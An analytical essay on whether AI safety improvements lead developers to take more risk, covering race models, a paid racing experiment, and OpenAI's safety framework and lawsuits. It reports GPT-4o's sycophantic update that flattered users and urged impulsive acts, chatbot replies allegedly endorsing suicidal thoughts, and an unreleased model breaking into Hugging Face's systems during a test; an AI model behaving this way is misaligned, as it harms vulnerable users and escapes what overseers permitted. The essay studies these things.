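The most practical advice in Trammell's post is to improve the safety of systems that a developer would deploy anyway. Suppose a developer with k = 1 can release either a medium system worth 1 or a strong system worth 3. The chance of survival is 80 percent with the medium system and 30 percent with the strong one. The developer compares 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and releases the medium system. If researchers raise the medium system's chance to 90 percent, the developer still releases it, and everyone is safer. If they instead raise the strong system's chance to 50 percent, its value rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, so the developer switches to it and the chance of survival falls from 80 to 50 percent.

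Trammell mentions a reason to do the opposite. Developers already put a lot of work into systems they are about to release, so outside researchers who join in may only replace work the developer would have done. Systems that are years from release get less attention.

He also recommends work on technologies where developers take a long time to respond to better safety. Where safety work makes capability cheaper, it should do more good with developers whose k is low. A developer that is content with the status quo has more to lose from a catastrophe, so it holds back more and has more room to expand when the danger falls.

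*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that company leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a danger they understand remains unsolved, so solving that danger brings deployment forward and leaves less time to address dangers that only a few specialists recognize. The essay therefore recommends making the hidden dangers easier to understand. Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for even the obvious problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". But that is evidence about a customer and doesn't show whether xAI itself would ever delay a release. Another objection is that researchers may have to solve the obvious problems of current models before they can learn to solve the hidden ones.

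Trammell also suggests measures that don't make the system safer. A developer that tests what its model can do may learn that it has underestimated the risk, and would then choose a lower C. Governments could require more safety work and limit C at the same time, so that the developer couldn't turn the safety gain into more capability.

The effect of such a limit depends on what it applies to. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single AI company, with no active rival, that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. One rule sets a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe per month. A company that reaches the ceiling must slow down until safety research has made further progress safe enough. If safety research is more productive than expected, the company can move faster, while the permitted monthly risk stays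 the same. Other rules fix how much computing power the company may use for each purpose. This also fixes when stronger models arrive, so better safety research reduces the risk. In Trammell's model, this means the company can use a safety gain to raise C under the first kind of rule but not under the second.

In Gan's main scenario, the last and strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows if the company did no safety research. Putting all computing power into safety research would close that gap in 17.2 months, and the company has at most 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research were half as productive, closing the gap would take more than 34 months, and the company would have to either exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. One policy that meets both limits leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent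 at full speed, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model leaves out ordinary failures, such as wrong drug doses or lost files. A company that satisfied the ceiling early could release its stronger AI models early, and any ordinary failures would also begin earlier.

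## Competing developers in two models and an experiment

The developer in Trammell's model chooses how much risk to take without facing competitors, whereas a real company that holds a model back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This pressure can change how developers respond to a new safeguard. Better safety leads rivals to take more risk in some formal models and less in others.

### Safety work in a race between two states

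Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states, one ahead of the other, that compete over a powerful technology, such as AI with military uses. Each state can deploy the technology at once or wait until it learns how to make it safer, and can choose a bolder or more cautious version. A bolder version improves a state's chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides, such as a crisis that escalates by accident. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the same trade-off between safety and performance. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory.

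Stafford and colleagues conclude that if the rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will reduce or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Two equally matched states each choose a careful or a bold version of a technology. If both choose the same version, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one is bold, it wins 70 percent of the time. Boldness therefore adds 20 percentage points to a state's chance of winning, whatever its rival does. The chance of causing a disaster is 2 percent for a careful version and 20 percent for a bold one. Each state loses 100 units in a disaster.

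If winning is worth 60 units more than losing, being bold gains a state 12 units, but the extra 18 points of disaster risk take away 18, so both states are careful. Then researchers halve the bold version's risk to 10 percent. The extra risk now takes away only 8 units, and both states switch to the bold version. Each still wins half the time but is now five times as likely to cause a disaster, so each state's expected payoff falls from 26 units to 10. A state that went back to being careful on its own would get only 6. Both states end up worse off, whereas Trammell's lone developer gained, by its own values, when safety work led it to take more risk.

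The value a state puts on beating its rival is a simple measure of the enmity between them. The table shows, for three levels of enmity, which version both states choose and the chance that each state's version causes a disaster.

| Disaster risk of the bold version | Winning is worth 20 | Winning is worth 60 | Winning is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | careful, 2% | careful, 2% | bold, 20% |
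| 10% | careful, 2% | bold, 10% | bold, 10% |
| 5% | bold, 5% | bold, 5% | bold, 5% |
| 1% | bold, 1% | bold, 1% | bold, 1% |

Developers who are bitter enemies deploy boldly from the start, so safety work can't make them less careful, and every improvement makes them safer. Friendlier rivals start out careful, so safety work helps only once it has made bold deployment less dangerous than the careful deployment they would otherwise have chosen. Greater enmity therefore makes safety work more likely to help, although it never makes the race safer.

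The example also shows that competition can either cause or prevent risk compensation. When the bold version's risk falls from 20 to 10 percent, only states that value winning at between 40 and 90 switch from careful to bold. States that value it less stay careful, and states that value it more were already bold.

### The same problem among companies

Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app on safety and performance, describes a similar scenario about companies. In it, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every developer. Some years later, the systems in use are as risky as those before the discovery, because each company has used the extra safety to build more capable systems than its rivals.

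Users of the app can vary how easy it is to make a high-performing system safe. In one scenario, small improvements don't increase total safety until companies reach a "performance boundary", which works like the cap in Trammell's model. Companies that care little about safety may already be at the boundary, so safety research helps most with them, for the same reason it helps with bitter enemies.

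Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also worked on the model behind the app, but the app's announcement is more reassuring than their abstract. The announcement calls a net increase in risk an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Such an increase requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The two-state example probably exaggerates the danger too, since its states can only be careful or bold. If they could choose something in between, they might offset only part of the safety gain.

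AI safeguards may not meet the requirement that an improvement work at every level of performance. A filter that stops today's model from helping with pathogens may fail on a much stronger model, and would then give the company little reason to release the stronger one. The app includes a scenario in which such limited safety insights reduce risk, and another in which improving only the leader's safety reduces it.

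### When faster safety progress slows a race

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Each firm can set its speed of development at any moment, anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once one firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When both firms are at the threshold, they can race at full speed or "pace" by advancing together at speed g.

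A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ whenever a firm is above the threshold. Two firms that race advance faster than two that pace by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this cutoff, the extra growth is worth the danger and the firms cannot keep pacing. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing falls behind, so it gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. If λ is above this second cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). If λ lies between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

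For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.45, which means a 36 percent chance of disaster per period, the firms race. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same hazard rules out permanent racing. Staying safe then slows the firms by a fifth of their top speed instead of half.

Faster safety progress therefore makes the firms more careful, which looks like the opposite of what Stafford and colleagues found, but the same model can also give a result like theirs. With g still at 0.5, a λ of 1.2 is high enough to rule out permanent racing, and the firms face no danger if they pace. If researchers then make it less dangerous to be above the threshold, cutting λ to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain pacing, and they face a 33 percent chance of disaster per period if they race.

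Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the models' different definitions of better safety. When the threshold rises faster, firms give up less by showing restraint, because they can stay safe and still grow quickly. A lower hazard above the threshold instead reduces the expected loss from recklessness, as does a safer bold version in the race between states.

Pacing also depends on the firms earning profits throughout, seeing each other's progress, and being able to speed up if the other does. When the first to deploy wins a decisive advantage, however, a state that waits may never get a chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy also weakens restraint, because a firm that can hide a model until release can build a lead before its rival notices. For a middle range of hazards, the firms keep pacing only if the delay before the rival notices is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest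 that external evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

### Competition as a rival explanation

Some models of the race leave no role for risk compensation, because fear of catastrophe doesn't restrain the developers. In Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do, takes almost everything. A catastrophe would ruin both competitors, whoever caused it. Waiting doesn't protect a developer from its rival's catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision whether to wait. A safeguard that removed the danger would therefore not make it less willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because a firm in their model can slow down and expect its rival to do the same, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration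 as given.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each spends a larger share on speed, and above a certain number they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that they would do so "because other firms are racing." A new competitor could therefore make every firm less careful even if safeguards stayed the same.

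*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. The outcomes differ because the companies compete for a prize and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first, before correcting for the shared danger, closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

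Gan assumed how fast the companies race and then set the strength of competition to produce that speed. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be if companies really behave this way. These percentages are therefore not evidence that competition drives real companies this hard.

Competition and safeguards can also work together, since a rival can give a company a reason to release a model and a filter can make it willing to. The timing of releases would help distinguish their effects. If competition is the main cause, companies should release models after their rivals do, even when a safeguard is late. If companies release models because a safeguard is ready, they should wait for it even when a rival has released first. Company policies can make this test harder to interpret, as OpenAI's does with a clause on how it may react to rivals.

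### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play a racing game for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

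Two Safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

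| Maximum risk | Share of moves that were Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always play Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61.2 | 59 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27.2 | 59 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 6.8 | 59 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found practically no difference, although two players who were always Unsafe could expect to earn four times as much at 60 percent as at 90 percent. Players' taste for gambles, measured before the race, didn't predict Unsafe moves either. One reason for playing Unsafe even at 90 percent is that a player who was always Safe against someone always Unsafe could expect only 5.4 units, compared with 6.8 if both were always Unsafe.

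At 10 percent, players chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often. This may be risk compensation, but the researchers added the group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

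Even if the whole difference is real, a rough calculation suggests that the extra Unsafe moves offset only about 3 percent of the safety gain. In the 60 percent group, a winner with the average share of Unsafe moves had a 33.5 percent risk of a setback. Cutting the maximum risk to 10 percent would have lowered that to 5.6 percent if behaviour had stayed the same. With the extra Unsafe moves, it was 6.4 percent.

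Players seemed to respond more to each other. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who began with an Unsafe move had 23 to 34 percent higher odds of playing Unsafe in later rounds, depending on the analysis. But the researchers didn't control what opponents did, and two players in a reckless pair will often both play Unsafe without one causing the other to. In an analysis that accounted for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, a player who had just played Safe had only about a third higher odds of playing Unsafe after an opponent's Unsafe move, and the estimate just missed statistical significance.

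The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, so players who were behind took more risks. But if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step ahead raised those odds by about 19 percent. When the researchers didn't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

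The rules also gave losing players a reason to be reckless other than fear of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payment for Unsafe moves at no risk. A company that trails its rivals isn't protected in this way, and its customers are even less protected. Stafford and colleagues predict that a state slightly behind a bitter enemy will cut corners to catch up, but this experiment gives that prediction little support.

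Every participant played against a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. But it suggests that people in a race may respond very little to a large change in danger. That counts against strong risk compensation, at least for players with £2 at stake and a few minutes to learn the game.

### Moderate harm in a race

Neither the models nor the experiment separates catastrophe from moderate harm. The states face a single shared disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose nothing until a disaster ends their profits. Tan mentions smaller disasters, but attributes them to the same failure as the large ones and argues that they wouldn't slow the race. In the experiment, a setback ruins the winner and hurts nobody else. A finding that safety work makes rivals bolder in one of these settings is therefore about the risk of the disaster itself. It applies to moderate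 harms such as wrong drug doses or lost files only if we also assume that bolder rivals' systems cause more of them.

If the bold version in the two-state example also does three times as much moderate harm as the careful one, the effect of making it safer depends on the rivals and on the size of the improvement. Between bitter enemies, halving the bold version's disaster risk makes disaster less likely and doesn't change moderate harm, because they were already using the bold version. Rivals who value winning at 60 respond to the same halving by switching from the careful version to the bold one, which increases both disaster risk and moderate harm. For disaster risk to fall while moderate harm rises, the rivals must have been using the careful version and the improvement must be very large. For example, if the bold version's disaster risk falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, the rivals who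 value winning at 60 switch to it, which halves their disaster risk from 2 percent to 1 percent and triples moderate harm.

The same can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model without any breakdown in cooperation. If a breakthrough suddenly raises the safety threshold, two firms that were pacing are then below it and advance at full speed until they reach it again. The risk of disaster stays at zero, but customers get stronger systems sooner, along with whatever ordinary failures those systems have. If faster safety progress instead leads racing firms to start pacing, stronger systems and their ordinary failures arrive later.

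## OpenAI's severe-harm framework and the harms of ChatGPT

The models and the experiment leave out most of the harm that AI products do in ordinary use. OpenAI has to deal with a great deal of this harm. By February 2026, more than 900 million people a week were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company also has a detailed policy on catastrophes, so its record is a good place to look for signs that such a policy makes managers more willing to accept lesser harms.

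### What the framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says in a footnote that it set the threshold this high to give the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work addresses many harms below that level.

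OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one. A model that reaches High generally needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

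OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to stop it.

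These criteria tend to exclude harm that builds up across many conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that ChatGPT's answers caused 20 suicides a week. More than 2,000 people would die in two years, and the definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to happen in one event. But OpenAI could change the model at any time, and people killed themselves before chatbots existed, so the risk would probably fail the last two criteria. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It would probably exclude these deaths too, because it counts losses from a single incident.

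The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in 2025. It argued that persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would handle them through its rules for model behavior, a ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a need for help from society "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

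Persuasion was the category closest to the harms that later reached the courts, but keeping it in the framework might have made little difference. The old Critical threshold required content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A chatbot can do harm with far less persuasive power by agreeing with what a troubled user already believes.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The rationale is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The clause lets OpenAI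 respond to the kind of pressure described in race models, but only within limits and in public. No such limits apply to lesser harms. For example, the clause would not require OpenAI to tell anyone if it tested less for flattery because a rival's chatbot was becoming more popular.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it found that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, it assessed Astra against the existing thresholds.

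### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, nine days after revising the framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model widely used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or much too eager to agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

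The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

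Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Expert testers who talked to the model didn't explicitly report sycophancy either. Some were more worried about changes in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

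The testers were uneasy about the update but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had liked it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

In the same account, OpenAI concedes that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block future launches and to add tests for sycophancy.

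So OpenAI had examined lesser harms less strictly than severe ones. This doesn't show that strictness about severe harms had made it careless about lesser ones, and safeguards against catastrophe probably hadn't emboldened it to release GPT-4o. In the April framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If managers believed this, fear of catastrophe wasn't holding back the release, so safeguards couldn't have made them bolder by removing that fear. At most, the tests that found the model too weak to pose such risks might have reassured them.

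### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculates in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, though the groups overlap.

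These are estimates of distress among users, and most of those people might have been just as distressed without ChatGPT. Some may have received good advice. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 150 out of 100,000 users show real signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 90 percent of them, or 135 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the other users, it adds about 200 people, so most of the people it flags are not in danger.

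We can learn more about harm from how often ChatGPT responds badly to such people. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses by 65 percent in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80 percent in those involving emotional reliance. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 percent. Clinicians working with OpenAI preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4o's, though two clinicians rating the same answer agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

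The number of sensitive conversations would have to almost triple to cancel a 65 percent reduction. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about an eighth between October 2025 and February 2026. If sensitive conversations grew at the same rate and the improvement lasted, the growth offset only about 7 percent of the gain, and there is no sign that the new protections caused the growth. However, people who hear that ChatGPT has become safer may also bring it more serious problems, which user numbers would not measure. OpenAI had already noticed in the spring of 2025 that many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year before.

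Harm that develops slowly is also harder to test for. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin (2026) argues that users can deteriorate over days or weeks, for instance by losing sleep or withdrawing from other people, even if no single answer looks unsafe. Most tests score one reply or a short exchange. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 percent on difficult tests spread over several conversations.

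Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice, tested six leading models in role plays written by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses about suicide, but almost all the models struggled with less obvious signs of risk. So protection against the most obvious failures has probably improved, but slower harms are still poorly measured.

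### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and on the same day OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying, "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse."

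The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If so, one possible reason is moral hazard, since copyright owners were already suing AI companies, whereas harm to a distressed user had had few consequences for OpenAI. But there is also a clinical reason to be cautious about blocking these conversations, since Morrin points out that people in crisis often improve while someone keeps talking to them and that an abrupt refusal may itself do harm.

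More families sued, and in early 2026 a California court brought a group of cases together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, traces the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. OpenAI replied in February 2026 that the cases were complex and people should reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. In August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

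State governments have since taken OpenAI to court. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some people to hurt themselves or others, and that the company misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some of the demands would also restrict self-improving AI, one of the severe risks in OpenAI's framework.

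In a statement quoted by *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

The growing number of suits is weak evidence that ChatGPT has become more dangerous, because one widely reported case can lead other families to look through a relative's conversations, much as more testing detects more infections among men on PrEP. A death after long use of ChatGPT is also weak evidence, by itself, that ChatGPT contributed to it. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 900 million would have about 80,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. The content of the conversations is better evidence,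 and if the plaintiffs describe it correctly, ChatGPT made some crises worse. That would show serious harm below OpenAI's threshold, but not why the company accepted the risk.

### Altman's plan to relax ChatGPT's restrictions

After the Raine suit, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In OpenAI's tests, models of this type had followed safety rules more consistently. The company also planned stronger protections for teenagers.

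On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious issues and had new tools, so it would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a version with a more human-like personality within weeks and, from December, erotica for adults who had verified their age.

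This nearly fits the definition of risk compensation. Altman cited new protections as the reason for loosening a restraint that had drawbacks for OpenAI. Whether users would be worse off depends on how well the new protections reach the people who need them.

Suppose a million people use a restricted chatbot, 1,500 of them are at risk, and it gives 10 percent of those 1,500 a bad answer, or 150 bad answers in total. The company then adds a detector that identifies 1,200 of the people at risk and sends them to a safer model, which gives bad answers only 3 percent of the time. If the restrictions stay in place for everyone else, the detected users get 36 bad answers and the 300 missed users get 30, for a total of 66. If the company relaxes the restrictions and the rate for missed users rises to 30 percent, they get 90 bad answers and the total is 126. The relaxation offsets about 70 percent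 of the gain. People at risk still get slightly fewer bad answers than before, but they would get more if the detector missed half of them.

Altman used protections against distress to justify relaxing other protections against distress. He didn't claim that better defences against biological weapons had made a friendlier chatbot acceptable. His post is therefore evidence that an AI company may use a safety gain to justify a more attractive product. That makes it more believable, but doesn't confirm, that safeguards against catastrophe encourage riskier deployment below the catastrophe threshold.

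OpenAI carried out only part of the plan on time. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer. It postponed the erotica from December to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. If OpenAI delayed because it could not reliably tell adults from children, a weak safeguard held back a release, as in Anthropic's pause. If other products took priority, the delay is not evidence about safeguards. The October distress figures do not help to judge the warmer model either, because OpenAI published them before releasing it.

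### Confidence, coverage, competition or attention

Astra was a better test of confidence in catastrophe safeguards. OpenAI decided that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, held it back for several weeks, and strengthened its protections. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI judged its safeguards, including these refusals, sufficient and released the model widely on 3 September 2026, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

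The safeguards allowed that release. Judging by OpenAI's own tests, they do not seem to have made the company less careful about lesser harms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorized transactions, gave safer answers in high-risk situations, and applied limits for users under 18 more consistently. Total harm could still rise if people give a more capable model much more work. It is also uncertain whether the danger of a catastrophe fell, because Astra can do more damage than Sol if someone gets past its protections.

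The simplest explanation for the harms in the lawsuits is that the framework never covered them and OpenAI left them to weaker procedures. OpenAI might have released the same chatbot with the same faults even without a policy on severe harm.

Commercial pressure explains why a company might tolerate those weaker procedures. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users in the trial liked it, and a more agreeable chatbot may keep people coming back. The Decoder describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states' lawyers accuse OpenAI of a "reckless pursuit of profit". But OpenAI doesn't always yield to commercial pressure. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and in August 2026 it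 paused some training despite the cost.

Finally, the framework may have drawn attention away from lesser harms. OpenAI set its high bar to direct attention to the most severe risks, and managers and testers have limited time. The GPT-4o review was thorough about tracked risks and informal about behaviour, which is consistent with this explanation but also with nobody ever having paid much attention to behaviour.

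Later events fit this explanation less well. After the first lawsuits, OpenAI put much more work into users in distress, consulting more than 170 clinicians. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Lawsuits and bad publicity may do more than the framework to determine what the company focuses on.

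The public evidence best supports missing coverage and the influence of user approval as explanations for the GPT-4o episode, and least supports confidence in catastrophe safeguards as an explanation. OpenAI's internal records could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in catastrophe safeguards | Managers cited a successful weapons or cyber review when they cut other tests or widened a release | They made the same choices for products that needed no such review |
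| Harms outside the framework | Behaviour checks were just as weak before December 2023 | Behaviour checks became weaker once the framework began |
| Commercial pressure | Managers overruled testers to meet usage targets or answer a rival's launch | They delayed popular features over behaviour problems while rivals went ahead |
| Attention drawn to severe harms | Staff or testing time moved from behaviour to weapons and cyber risks | Both kinds of testing grew together |

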